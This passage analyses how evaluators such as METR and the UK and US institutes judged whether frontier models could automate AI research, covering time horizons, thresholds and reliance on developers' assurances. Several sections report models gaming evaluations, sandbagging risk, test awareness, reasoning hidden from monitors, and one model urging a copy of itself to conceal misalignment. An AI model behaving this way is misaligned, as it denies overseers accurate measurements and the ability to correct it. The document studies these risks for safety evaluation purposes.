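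A verdict on risk depends on what level of speed-up would be dangerous. METR's level of concern in 2025 was a tenfold speed-up for researchers who use AI, compared with researchers who have no AI help, so it measures researcher uplift rather than the pace of progress. Under the rough formula that Cotra later used, which gives labour and computing power equal weight, ten times the labour makes algorithms improve about 3.2 times as fast. If algorithms and computing power had previously contributed equally to progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, total progress would be about twice as fast. On these assumptions, METR's level of concern was close to Anthropic's threshold of July 2026 and far below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level.

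The next step is to work out what a tenfold speed-up would require. METR explained this in its November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Somebody has to read, correct and understand the code that an AI agent writes, and in at least some areas METR thinks this takes more than a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken. If checking takes exactly a tenth, an agent that writes code instantly can make an engineer at most ten times faster. If it takes a fifth, the limit is five times. A tenfold speed-up would therefore need almost complete automation of engineering, with very little human oversight. (The limit disappears if a laboratory lets other models do the checking, but then those models have to be reliable too.)

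GPT-5 was far from reliable enough to automate AI research. Its 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, so it would fail more often than not at tasks that take an engineer a whole morning.

METR also had to connect test scores to real work. In its experience, agents did worse in real work than in tests. Agents that could solve many hour-long coding problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR had also run a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August. METR therefore treats a model's time horizon as a rough upper limit on its usefulness in practice.

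This inference is reasonable for GPT-5, but it is based on agents with time horizons of an hour or two. The gap between tests and real work could narrow as agents become more capable, and METR described its trial as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting.

GPT-5 had a large safety margin. In November, METR wrote that even a horizon of 20 hours would be below what it considers necessary for catastrophic risk through research automation or rogue replication. Twenty hours is almost nine times GPT-5's horizon, or a little over three doublings. Reaching it would take 22 months at the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, or about a year at a faster pace of one every four months. The wide interval around GPT-5's horizon did little to weaken the verdict, because even starting from the top of that interval, reaching 20 hours at the faster pace would take between eight and nine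 months.

Finally, METR extended its conclusion to models that OpenAI had not yet built, because automated research and the theft of a model's weights can both happen before a public release. If METR had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed when it received the model. METR said its conclusions would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. Its figure for o3 was 1 hour 30 minutes, so another such step would lead to about three and a half hours.

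That assurance is of limited use because it covers the next model only if that model is not much more capable, and it doesn't indicate how soon OpenAI might exceed that limit. METR acknowledged in November that defining further development by the resulting gain in capability was circular, and said it would use calendar time or computing power in future.

### Whether GPT-5 could have done better

The argument fails if GPT-5 could do far more than it did in METR's tests. This could happen if METR gave it too few tokens to finish long tasks. METR plotted the horizons of several models against the tokens they used, and concluded that the models it tested were unlikely to benefit from more tokens. It later allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's largest budget until then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million.

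Faulty tasks could also have lowered the score. After examining failed runs, METR was confident that GPT-5 lacked the ability to do at least seven of the tasks it never completed. Other failures were spurious because the instructions were ambiguous or the agent lacked the necessary tools. When METR recalculated the results in November without seven tasks it considered problematic, GPT-5's horizon rose by about 28%, to just under three hours.

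Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test, is harder to rule out. METR's main evidence was GPT-5's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. An automated monitor based on OpenAI's o4-mini checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR's staff read some of the reasoning themselves and saw that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and even changed its approach to suit the kind of test. It correctly identified both METR and the task in one run, but guessed wrong in others.

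METR admitted that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the tests on purpose, because METR had taken no rigorous countermeasures. It thought GPT-5 was very unlikely to be able to do this consistently without leaving traces in its reasoning. But the absence of such traces would be weak evidence if OpenAI had trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its chain of thought. METR could not inspect the training, so it asked OpenAI whether it had done this.

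The questions formed what METR calls an assurance checklist. METR used it again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with two additions.

| What METR needed to be true | OpenAI's assurances on GPT-5 | OpenAI's assurances on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or mislead METR | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The same |
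| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or sabotage | Its measured abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed | The same |
| METR's results matched what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted them, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | OpenAI knew of no such evidence, and had shared any such technique or tool with METR |
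| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | Not in the published summary | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight of its security-critical work |
| The assumptions behind METR's forecast were reasonable | Not in the published summary | Confidential |

All of these answers come from OpenAI, and METR said in November that it had not independently verified them and was assuming they were true. The public has only a summary because METR redacted further details and specific wording from the GPT-5 checklist, as METR's Lucas Sato explained on LessWrong. METR did the work on tokens, faulty tasks and chains of thought itself, but it needed OpenAI's permission to see the model's reasoning and OpenAI's assurances about training to interpret that reasoning.

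METR said that the background information made it much more confident than in earlier evaluations. So METR could reach a verdict on GPT-5, after saying so little about o3, partly because OpenAI had told it more. Better testing cannot replace the most important assurance. METR (2026) wrote in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol that an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation cannot establish whether models are merely learning to evade monitoring, because this requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

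This weakens the GPT-5 verdict on strategic deception more than the one on research automation, because the deception verdict relies heavily on OpenAI's account of the training. The research automation verdict relies on that account less. To pose that risk, GPT-5 would have had to hide an ability several times greater than the one METR measured, and its score was in line with years of results from other models.

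### OpenAI's conclusion on GPT-5

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 improved modestly on all of the company's self-improvement tests but did not reach the High threshold. The tests included reproducing OpenAI employees' code changes, replicating published AI research and competing in machine-learning contests.

OpenAI ran a test that had no counterpart in METR's suite. The company collected 20 problems that had each delayed one of its major projects by at least a day, such as an unexplained drop in performance or a subtle bug, and asked models to find the cause from the original code and records. GPT-5 scored 2%, the highest score of any model at the time. Diagnosing such problems is much closer to a researcher's daily work than writing a self-contained program. Outsiders could not build this test without OpenAI's internal records.

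OpenAI and METR both gave reassuring assessments of GPT-5, but they judged it against different thresholds. The mid-career engineering assistant described in OpenAI's High threshold might only double a researcher's output, while METR's threshold was a tenfold speed-up. If OpenAI was right that GPT-5 fell short of High, it is very unlikely that the model made researchers ten times faster. METR's finding is much weaker evidence that GPT-5 fell short of High, since a model could pass OpenAI's threshold and still be far from a tenfold speed-up.

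METR's verdict was broader in other ways, because it also covered rogue replication, sabotage and the next stage of development. OpenAI put its summary of METR's work in the self-improvement section of the system card, right after its own test results. A reader could easily take the summary as outside confirmation that GPT-5 was below OpenAI's High threshold, but METR had not assessed GPT-5 against that threshold.

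### The forecast in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report

METR's next assessment, published on 19 November 2025, covered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model specialised for coding. METR had received an early version on 4 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing, and METR collected most of its published results after that warning. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

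This time METR assessed only research automation and rogue replication. It left out sabotage of the laboratory because it had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and thought a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the developer.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and an 80% horizon of about half an hour. METR recalculated the 50% horizon on assumptions more favourable to the model. Removing seven problematic tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting the runs in which the model had cheated raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR judged that even this estimate was far from concerning. With OpenAI's own Codex harness, METR estimated a horizon of less than an hour.

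The search for sandbagging was smaller than in August. METR analysed 81 transcripts, 50 of which came from tests of misbehaviour rather than from its time-horizon tasks. A monitor based on GPT-5 flagged seven runs, all false alarms. In earlier work, the same kind of monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could have missed some real ones.

METR then forecast how far OpenAI might get in the next six months, which avoided the circularity of the GPT-5 report. The calculation had three steps:

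1. METR resampled its data many times. Each resample gave a plausible horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models.
2. It projected each horizon forward at the matching growth rate, starting 60 days in the past in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, a value that only one projection in forty exceeded.

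For April 2026 this gave 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR believed most other extrapolations of the trend would also stay below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its upper limit. It had chosen the 60-day head start before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. Confidential information from OpenAI later made METR more confident in the limit, but readers cannot check that information.

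METR argued that a model with a 20-hour time horizon would still be safe because doing research at ten times the normal speed requires much greater reliability than such a model would have. METR said it would probably have less than a 50% chance of completing projects that take an expert longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it, or setting up a system that keeps language models running through hardware failures. Its 80% horizon would be about four times shorter, so it would also fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks, such as building an expert player for a new board game.

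METR had little direct experience of tasks this long. Two of its five examples of 20-hour projects were hypothetical, and it had versions of the other three in various stages of construction. It tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of the model on two of these, a program that tells people when and where to stargaze and a text-based adventure game. They failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had, although one attempt at the stargazing program got notably further. These failures are good evidence about the November 2025 model, but the claim that a model able to do half of such projects would still be safe is a judgement about a kind of system nobody had yet tested.

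METR concluded that six more months of development would pose low risk if trends held. It could not rule out a break in the trend, such as one caused by an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. This exception is serious because early warning would be most valuable if capabilities jumped suddenly.

OpenAI again made a narrower finding, without a forecast. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the model improved modestly across the self-improvement tests without reaching the High threshold, though OpenAI described the model's gains in diagnosing the company's own past problems as meaningful. A model just below High in November could have a successor above it by spring without contradicting METR's six-month conclusion.

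### The forecast and the models of 2026

The OpenAI models that METR measured in early 2026 stayed below the forecast limit. Aigazine reported a horizon of roughly 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR added to its results page in February. GPT-5.4 followed in April with 5.7 hours, according to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*. GPT-5.4's horizon would have been 13 hours, almost exactly at the limit, if METR had counted the runs in which the model exploited the test code.

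Staying under a deliberately high limit is a weak test of a forecast. A better test is to compare the result with what ordinary growth would have produced. From 2 hours 42 minutes in November, doubling every seven months would give about 4.3 hours by 10 April, and doubling every four months would give about 6.1 hours. GPT-5.4 was close to the faster pace, so METR's assumption that the trend would continue was sound for OpenAI's public models over those five months.

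The 2025 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable because METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January. On 8 May, METR still listed GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published time horizon. The forecast was also meant to cover models that OpenAI used internally, but METR published no measurements of those.

The forecast did not cover other companies, and Anthropic was moving faster. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, twice as long as OpenAI's models and only a little below the limit that METR had calculated for OpenAI in April. The November 2025 verdict therefore did not cover the whole industry. METR announced plans to do so in its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November. It would assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, then combine the results into public assessments of the risk from the whole industry.

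METR's own checks had also exposed a problem with the 20-hour limit. To find the longest horizon its tasks could measure, METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the problematic tasks. Both figures are below 20 hours, even though METR thought that no real agent limited to one attempt per task could come close to them. METR could use the tasks to show that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was far below the limit, but they were poorly suited to showing whether a later model had crossed it.

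The enlarged set of tasks had the same problem. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had never called 20 hours dangerous, and a model that passed it would not necessarily make researchers ten times faster. But METR had argued that risk was low by showing that models would stay below 20 hours, and it could not use these tasks to show this for a model that came close to that limit.

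## Reaching a verdict when the test stops working

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR's estimate could be 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR kept giving verdicts but had to base them on other evidence, much of it from the developers.

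### Too few hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs shorter tasks that the model mostly completes and longer ones that it mostly fails. METR had few of these longer tasks for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, so it had to extend its curve past most of its data.

Small differences in success rate then have large effects on the estimated horizon. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 70% of eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 30 hours. If the model completed 65% of the eight-hour tasks instead, the horizon would be 18 hours, and at 75% it would be 64 hours. METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so five percentage points amount to one or two tasks. METR fits its curve to all its tasks, which makes the estimate somewhat more stable, but the short tasks give little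 information about where a strong model starts to fail.

"At least 16 hours" is a lower bound, but judging a model safe requires an upper bound. In June, METR (2026) tried to find one for Claude Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks, some centred on research and development, instead of the whole suite. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR could not establish an upper bound, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

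METR therefore relied instead on the trend in past progress. Its results were consistent with a model roughly as capable as that trend would predict, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported this. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

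This is much weaker reassurance than METR gave about GPT-5 in 2025, when it thought even a tenfold speed-up of researchers unlikely. A model that could do 90% of a six-week project but needed a person for the rest might speed researchers up tenfold without being able to do the project fully and reliably.

METR's more direct evidence against full automation came from watching the model work. Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. In a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. Time horizons hardly measure these failures of judgement, which bear directly on whether the model could replace a researcher. But the evidence is limited, because METR gave no rate for such mistakes and the poor choices came from a single open-ended task.

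### Three horizons for one model

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the raw chain of thought and a setup guide for its Codex harness. The company had also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's Frontier Risk Report, a May study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

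METR ran its usual software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with ReAct, a simple harness in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer when it was supposed to solve the problem. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three scoring rules.

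| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done these tasks honestly |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are a fair sample of what the model can do |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given | A model that can cheat at a task could also have done it properly |

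Excluding the runs in which a model cheated removes some of the data METR most needs. Suppose the model cheats in all six of METR's runs of a 30-hour task. The standard rule counts these as six failures, which is strong evidence that such tasks are too hard for it. If METR drops the runs, it has no result for that task. This happened with several informative long tasks. METR then had to extrapolate, as it did with Mythos Preview, but from even less data. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

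The 71-hour figure is probably also too high. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. If GPT-5.6 Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, most of the runs METR dropped would otherwise have failed, and the remaining runs overstate the model's ability.

The standard rule can also understate a model's ability, since a model may cheat at a task it could have done honestly just because cheating is quicker. Counting cheating as success is the hardest rule to defend as a measure of research ability, because finding a leaked answer may take the same few minutes whether the task takes a person two hours or forty. The skill used in cheating could still matter for other risks, such as sabotage.

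A laboratory that wants an experiment done gains nothing from a faked result, so the standard rule gives a reasonable estimate of the model's current usefulness. An evaluator of risk also has to ask what the model could do if OpenAI trained it to stop cheating, and 11.3 hours could be far too low an estimate of that. To find out, METR would need honest attempts at the long tasks. It may be able to get more of them by changing its instructions, since it believes that the harness prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats. If so, METR might also have measured a different horizon for the same model had it worded the tasks differently.

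Even the lowest figure depends on METR catching the cheating, because any successful cheating that its software and reviewers miss still counts as a success and raises the horizon.

The choice of scoring rule mattered much less for earlier models. Counting cheating as success raised the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about half and slightly more than doubled that of GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it multiplied the horizon by at least 24, which is about four and a half doublings, or 16 months of progress at METR's latest estimate of the pace. The model's high rate of cheating explains only part of this difference. The suite also has so few long tasks that a handful of extra successes on them can push the fitted horizon far beyond the length of the longest task.

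METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

### The verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It believed the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

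This argument works only if the best existing models were well short of automating research. METR had some evidence for that from its Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's summary, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check, but they were significantly weaker at problems requiring strategic judgement.

Unlike the GPT-5 verdict, this one addresses a threshold in OpenAI's own policy. METR's evidence bears most directly on whether the model is a superhuman research agent. It also counts against the other sign of the Critical threshold, a fivefold speedup in progress, because a company that had kept up that pace for months should have had a model well ahead of the trend. METR gave no verdict on the lower High threshold.

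METR's verdict was only partly independent of OpenAI. METR has measured the trend itself for years, but a trend only predicts what the next model will be like, and testing a model is meant to check that prediction. The evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol itself consisted of METR's own inconclusive runs and scores from OpenAI. METR's post does not name the benchmarks or give the scores, so readers cannot judge how strongly they support the conclusion.

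Honest error is a more realistic worry than invented scores, which would have been a considerable risk for OpenAI because outsiders can repeat many benchmarks once a model is public. OpenAI's benchmarks could also have had too few hard tasks, or the model could have cheated on them without OpenAI noticing, and METR would then have repeated OpenAI's mistake. A company can also leave out unfavourable scores without saying anything false. METR was independent mainly in its judgement, because it decided that its own measurement was unusable and how much weight to give OpenAI's.

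OpenAI had the right to review the text, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight" that the public could rely on. METR still considered the arrangement an excellent step forward and supported trying out such evaluations before anyone sets up a formal oversight relationship.

Later measurements suggest that METR was right to discount the highest figure. If GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon had been 270 hours in June, it would have been ten times as long as those of the best public models that Kinniment and colleagues measured five months later. The later tasks were different and harder, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

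### Models that recognise a test

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial situational awareness, meaning that it understood a good deal about its own circumstances, and that it reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that works out how METR will score it may try to get a high score without doing the work, which makes it seem more capable than it is. It may also fail on purpose, which makes it seem less capable. METR may catch cheating by examining what the model submits. Deliberate failure is harder to catch because it looks like any other failed run, unless the model's written reasoning reveals it.

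METR was somewhat reassured that it and OpenAI could see GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour. OpenAI had avoided training against the chain of thought, monitored the model's use inside the company and told METR about incidents. METR reasoned that these practices would also have exposed worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

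The reasoning is sensible but incomplete. A power-seeking model would have more reason to hide its aims than to hide a shortcut in a coding task, so catching shortcuts is limited evidence that OpenAI would catch anything worse. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

Anthropic has published figures from its automated behavioural audits on how often its models act on a suspicion that they are being tested. An investigator reviews each transcript using interpretability tools, which give a partial view of the model's internal states, and a judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong,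 reports that the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how, or how much, this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior. The audits also examine conduct, not ability, so nobody can convert the 43% into an error in a time-horizon estimate. To do that, an evaluator would have to compare scores on the same tasks when the model suspects a test and when it doesn't.

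For GPT-5, METR's main protection against deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, was to read the chain of thought. This works less well on a model that can control what it writes there. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) ranks it among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found no sandbagging, but that result is less reassuring for a model with these abilities.

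### The September evaluations of Claude

By September 2026, METR was deliberately relying on information from developers. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic and on background trends. Anthropic supplied scores for Mythos 5.1 and other models on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about capabilities and control, and let METR interview a member of its AI R&D Intel team. METR supplemented this with its own tests during ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible.

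METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. It again had ten business days of access, and it ran five tasks, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which uses a collection of rated arguments to test conceptual reasoning. The speedrun avoids some of the trouble with the older suite, because a model can keep improving its time after it has matched a human result. But METR cannot directly convert faster training into hours of human work, so the result doesn't extend its time-horizon series.

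METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model. These two questions are closer to the developers' thresholds than a time horizon is. Tests of the model can help answer the first question, but they provide little evidence of how fast Anthropic's past research progressed.

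Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is more definite. Anthropic judged that the model's research abilities matched or slightly exceeded those of Mythos 5.1 and were "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. It reported that findings from external testing were consistent with this conclusion.

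By Anthropic's account, the outside evidence supported its conclusion. But METR had said that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. METR's questions also contain no figure to compare with Anthropic's doubling. METR's finding could therefore be consistent with Anthropic's claim about pace without having tested it, and the only evidence for that claim in the system card's summary is Anthropic's own.

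Anthropic also described METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 as consistent with its own assessment that the risk from automated research was low. This agreement adds even less evidence, since METR relied primarily on Anthropic's data, but it does suggest that an informed outsider who looked at the data did not reach a very different view.

METR's November rating of Opus 5.5 as borderline at designing evaluations makes "far from substituting" seem a little less certain. But that work is only a small part of what Anthropic's researchers do, so the rating doesn't contradict the system card.

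Anthropic also had a stronger model than Opus 5.5 at the time. On 23 September, the day after the system card came out, METR recorded its observations of an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, and it published them on 9 November. METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because of its strong speedrun result and Anthropic's answers in the questionnaire and interview. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. For its broader view, METR referred readers to the assessment it had since carried out at Anthropic with much more internal information.

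## What the UK and US government testers have measured

The British and American government institutes have mostly published scores, leaving readers to work out what the scores mean for AI research automation. With public money and access to national security staff, the institutes may be better placed than METR, whose verdicts depend partly on what developers choose to tell it. The institutes' joint tests of two models in late 2024 show their methods in the most detail.

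### The joint tests of 2024

On 19 November 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, published the results of their pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been released four weeks earlier (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, which covered biology, cybersecurity, safeguards and AI development. They included AI development because they reasoned that a model that can't help with a cyberattack might still help somebody build one that can.

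The American institute used MLAgentBench, a collection of problems in which an agent tries to make a machine-learning model faster or more accurate. In one of them, the agent trains an image classifier to identify marine wildlife in undersea photographs. The agent had five attempts at each of nine tasks, with up to 60 messages per attempt. The institute scored each result on a scale from a simple starting solution to the best human entry:

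score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best human result − starting result)

If the starting solution is right 60% of the time and the best human entry 90%, an agent whose solution is right 77% of the time scores 57%. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%. The previous version averaged 46% in the institute's detailed table and 48% in its summary. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

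The agent got more than halfway to the best human entry on tasks that left out much of a research engineer's job. The institute dropped four of the original 13 tasks because they came with little or no usable starter code, so the agent would have spent much of its time building a first working solution. It also expanded the instructions so that agents wasted less time finding out how it would score them. These changes are reasonable for measuring how well a model improves an existing program, but they mean the score is no evidence about whether a model can decide what to build or what to measure.

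The British institute used 14 families of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning. It adapted just over half of them from METR, which was also the source of most of its estimates of how long the tasks take people. Only two families were in machine learning. One was to fix a faulty training run (one to two hours for an expert), and the other was to write an efficient program that removes duplicates from a dataset (six hours). The upgraded Sonnet fixed the training run in a tenth of its attempts and never succeeded at the second task.

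Staff also read some of the transcripts. On the duplicates task, the upgraded Sonnet tried a wider range of solutions than the other models, but it did not test its programs on a sample of the data or check which parts were slow. It often went straight to a plausible solution instead of experimenting first. These observations are better evidence of research ability than the averages, because research is largely experimenting.

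A month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published similar tests of OpenAI's o1.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November) | Best comparison model (November) | o1 (December) | Best comparison model (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench (US) | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine learning (UK) | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

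The early version of o1 that the institutes tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adapted their harness to help it recover from errors, and said that a version better at using tools might score higher on many tests. These problems probably hurt its score most on a family of tasks with deliberately unreliable tools, where o1 succeeded 24% of the time and its predecessor, o1-preview, 73%. Without that family, o1 averages 54% on the software tasks and the upgraded Sonnet 66%, so the problems may explain some of the gap but not all of it.

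The scores also depended heavily on the test set-up. The same older Claude 3.5 Sonnet model scored 46% on MLAgentBench in November and 30% in December, while the upgraded version fell from 57% to 49%. The institutes had tuned their agents to the two Claude models in November, then adapted them to o1 in December. Chance may also have affected the scores because there were so few tasks. A ten-point gap between two models in either report is therefore weak evidence that one is better at AI research.

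On average, o1 did no better on MLAgentBench than the best comparison models, but taking the best of ten attempts at each task raised its score from 48% to 81%, slightly ahead of the others. A laboratory could also keep the best of several attempts wherever it can easily check results, so an average score understates an agent's usefulness for that kind of research.

The institutes drew no conclusion about risk in either report. They warned readers not to treat the results as an indication that a model was "safe or appropriate for release", because they had tested only a few areas for a limited time. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost, so the scores might understate what the models could do. Even so, the machine-learning results could have supported a conclusion that the risk of full automation was low, since a model that usually fails to fix a faulty training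 run cannot replace the staff who do this work.

METR was also withholding verdicts at the time, so the difference between it and the institutes became clear only in 2025.

The developers published little about these tests. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* names both institutes and METR as outside testers of the upgraded Sonnet. OpenAI's o1 system card mentions the institutes' work but does not include the results.

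### British results since 2024

In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls it the institute's first public overview. The report's main result on software is that the best models' success rate on tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

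AISI's result is roughly what METR's measurements would suggest, since METR put the 50% horizons of leading models from that spring and summer at about two hours. If AISI still uses the tasks it adapted from METR in 2024, the two results are only partly independent. AISI relied on experts' estimates of how long each task takes. It calls the tasks "well-scoped", so its result, like METR's, provides little evidence about research judgement.

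AISI also has a set of tasks called "simplified AI R&D", which it associates with the risk of AI greatly speeding up AI development. The scores appear in the report's opening chart, but the text gives no figures for them. AISI gave much more detail about self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. It named the benchmark, gave success rates (under 5% for the best model of early 2023 and over 60% for two models by summer 2025) and explained that models were weakest at the later stages.

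AISI also did not label any model or company in its charts, because it wanted to show trends, not rank developers. Readers therefore cannot compare a score with a developer's own conclusion about the same model. AISI adds that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot fine-tune them (train them further on particular tasks) and does not always build a special harness. It searched over 2,700 transcripts from past tests for deliberate underperformance and found no model reasoning openly about it.

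AISI has published many more findings in 2026, but it announced no test of AI research automation on its blog up to late October. The closest is an October study of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Reproducing published work is a research skill, but AISI ran the study to learn whether restricting access to such tools still works, not to measure how much agents speed up AI research.

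Other AISI work is relevant to whether automated research would be safe. In April, AISI reported on tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, which are more about a model's willingness to do harm than its research ability. In July, it described its attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally, which relates to METR's question about whether a company would catch misbehaving agents.

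System cards, including the one for GPT-5.5, also don't show the institutes testing for research automation. The AI research section of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, lists a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, two internal test suites and an internal survey on the model's use. One suite has six tasks, including training a language model and writing a compiler. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) relied only on a comparison, concluding that the model was below the automated R&D threshold because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This argument is sound if Anthropic was right about Mythos 5, but METR's conclusion about that model was tentative.

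AISI's clearest statement on the subject is its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, an introduction to how companies use AI to build AI. The primer describes agents that write code, repair research infrastructure, run experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, which fits METR's view that models are weakest at strategic judgement. AISI warns that faster research could outpace efforts to measure capabilities and develop safeguards, but considers it uncertain how far or fast automation will go. The primer describes the industry in general, so it doesn't show whether any one company has reached a threshold.

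### How many tokens a test allows

AISI may have contributed more through its work on testing methods. Its paper *More compute, more capability* (2026) varied how many tokens an agent could use in a test. Raising the limit from one million to ten million improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. Newer models gained more from a higher limit than older ones did.

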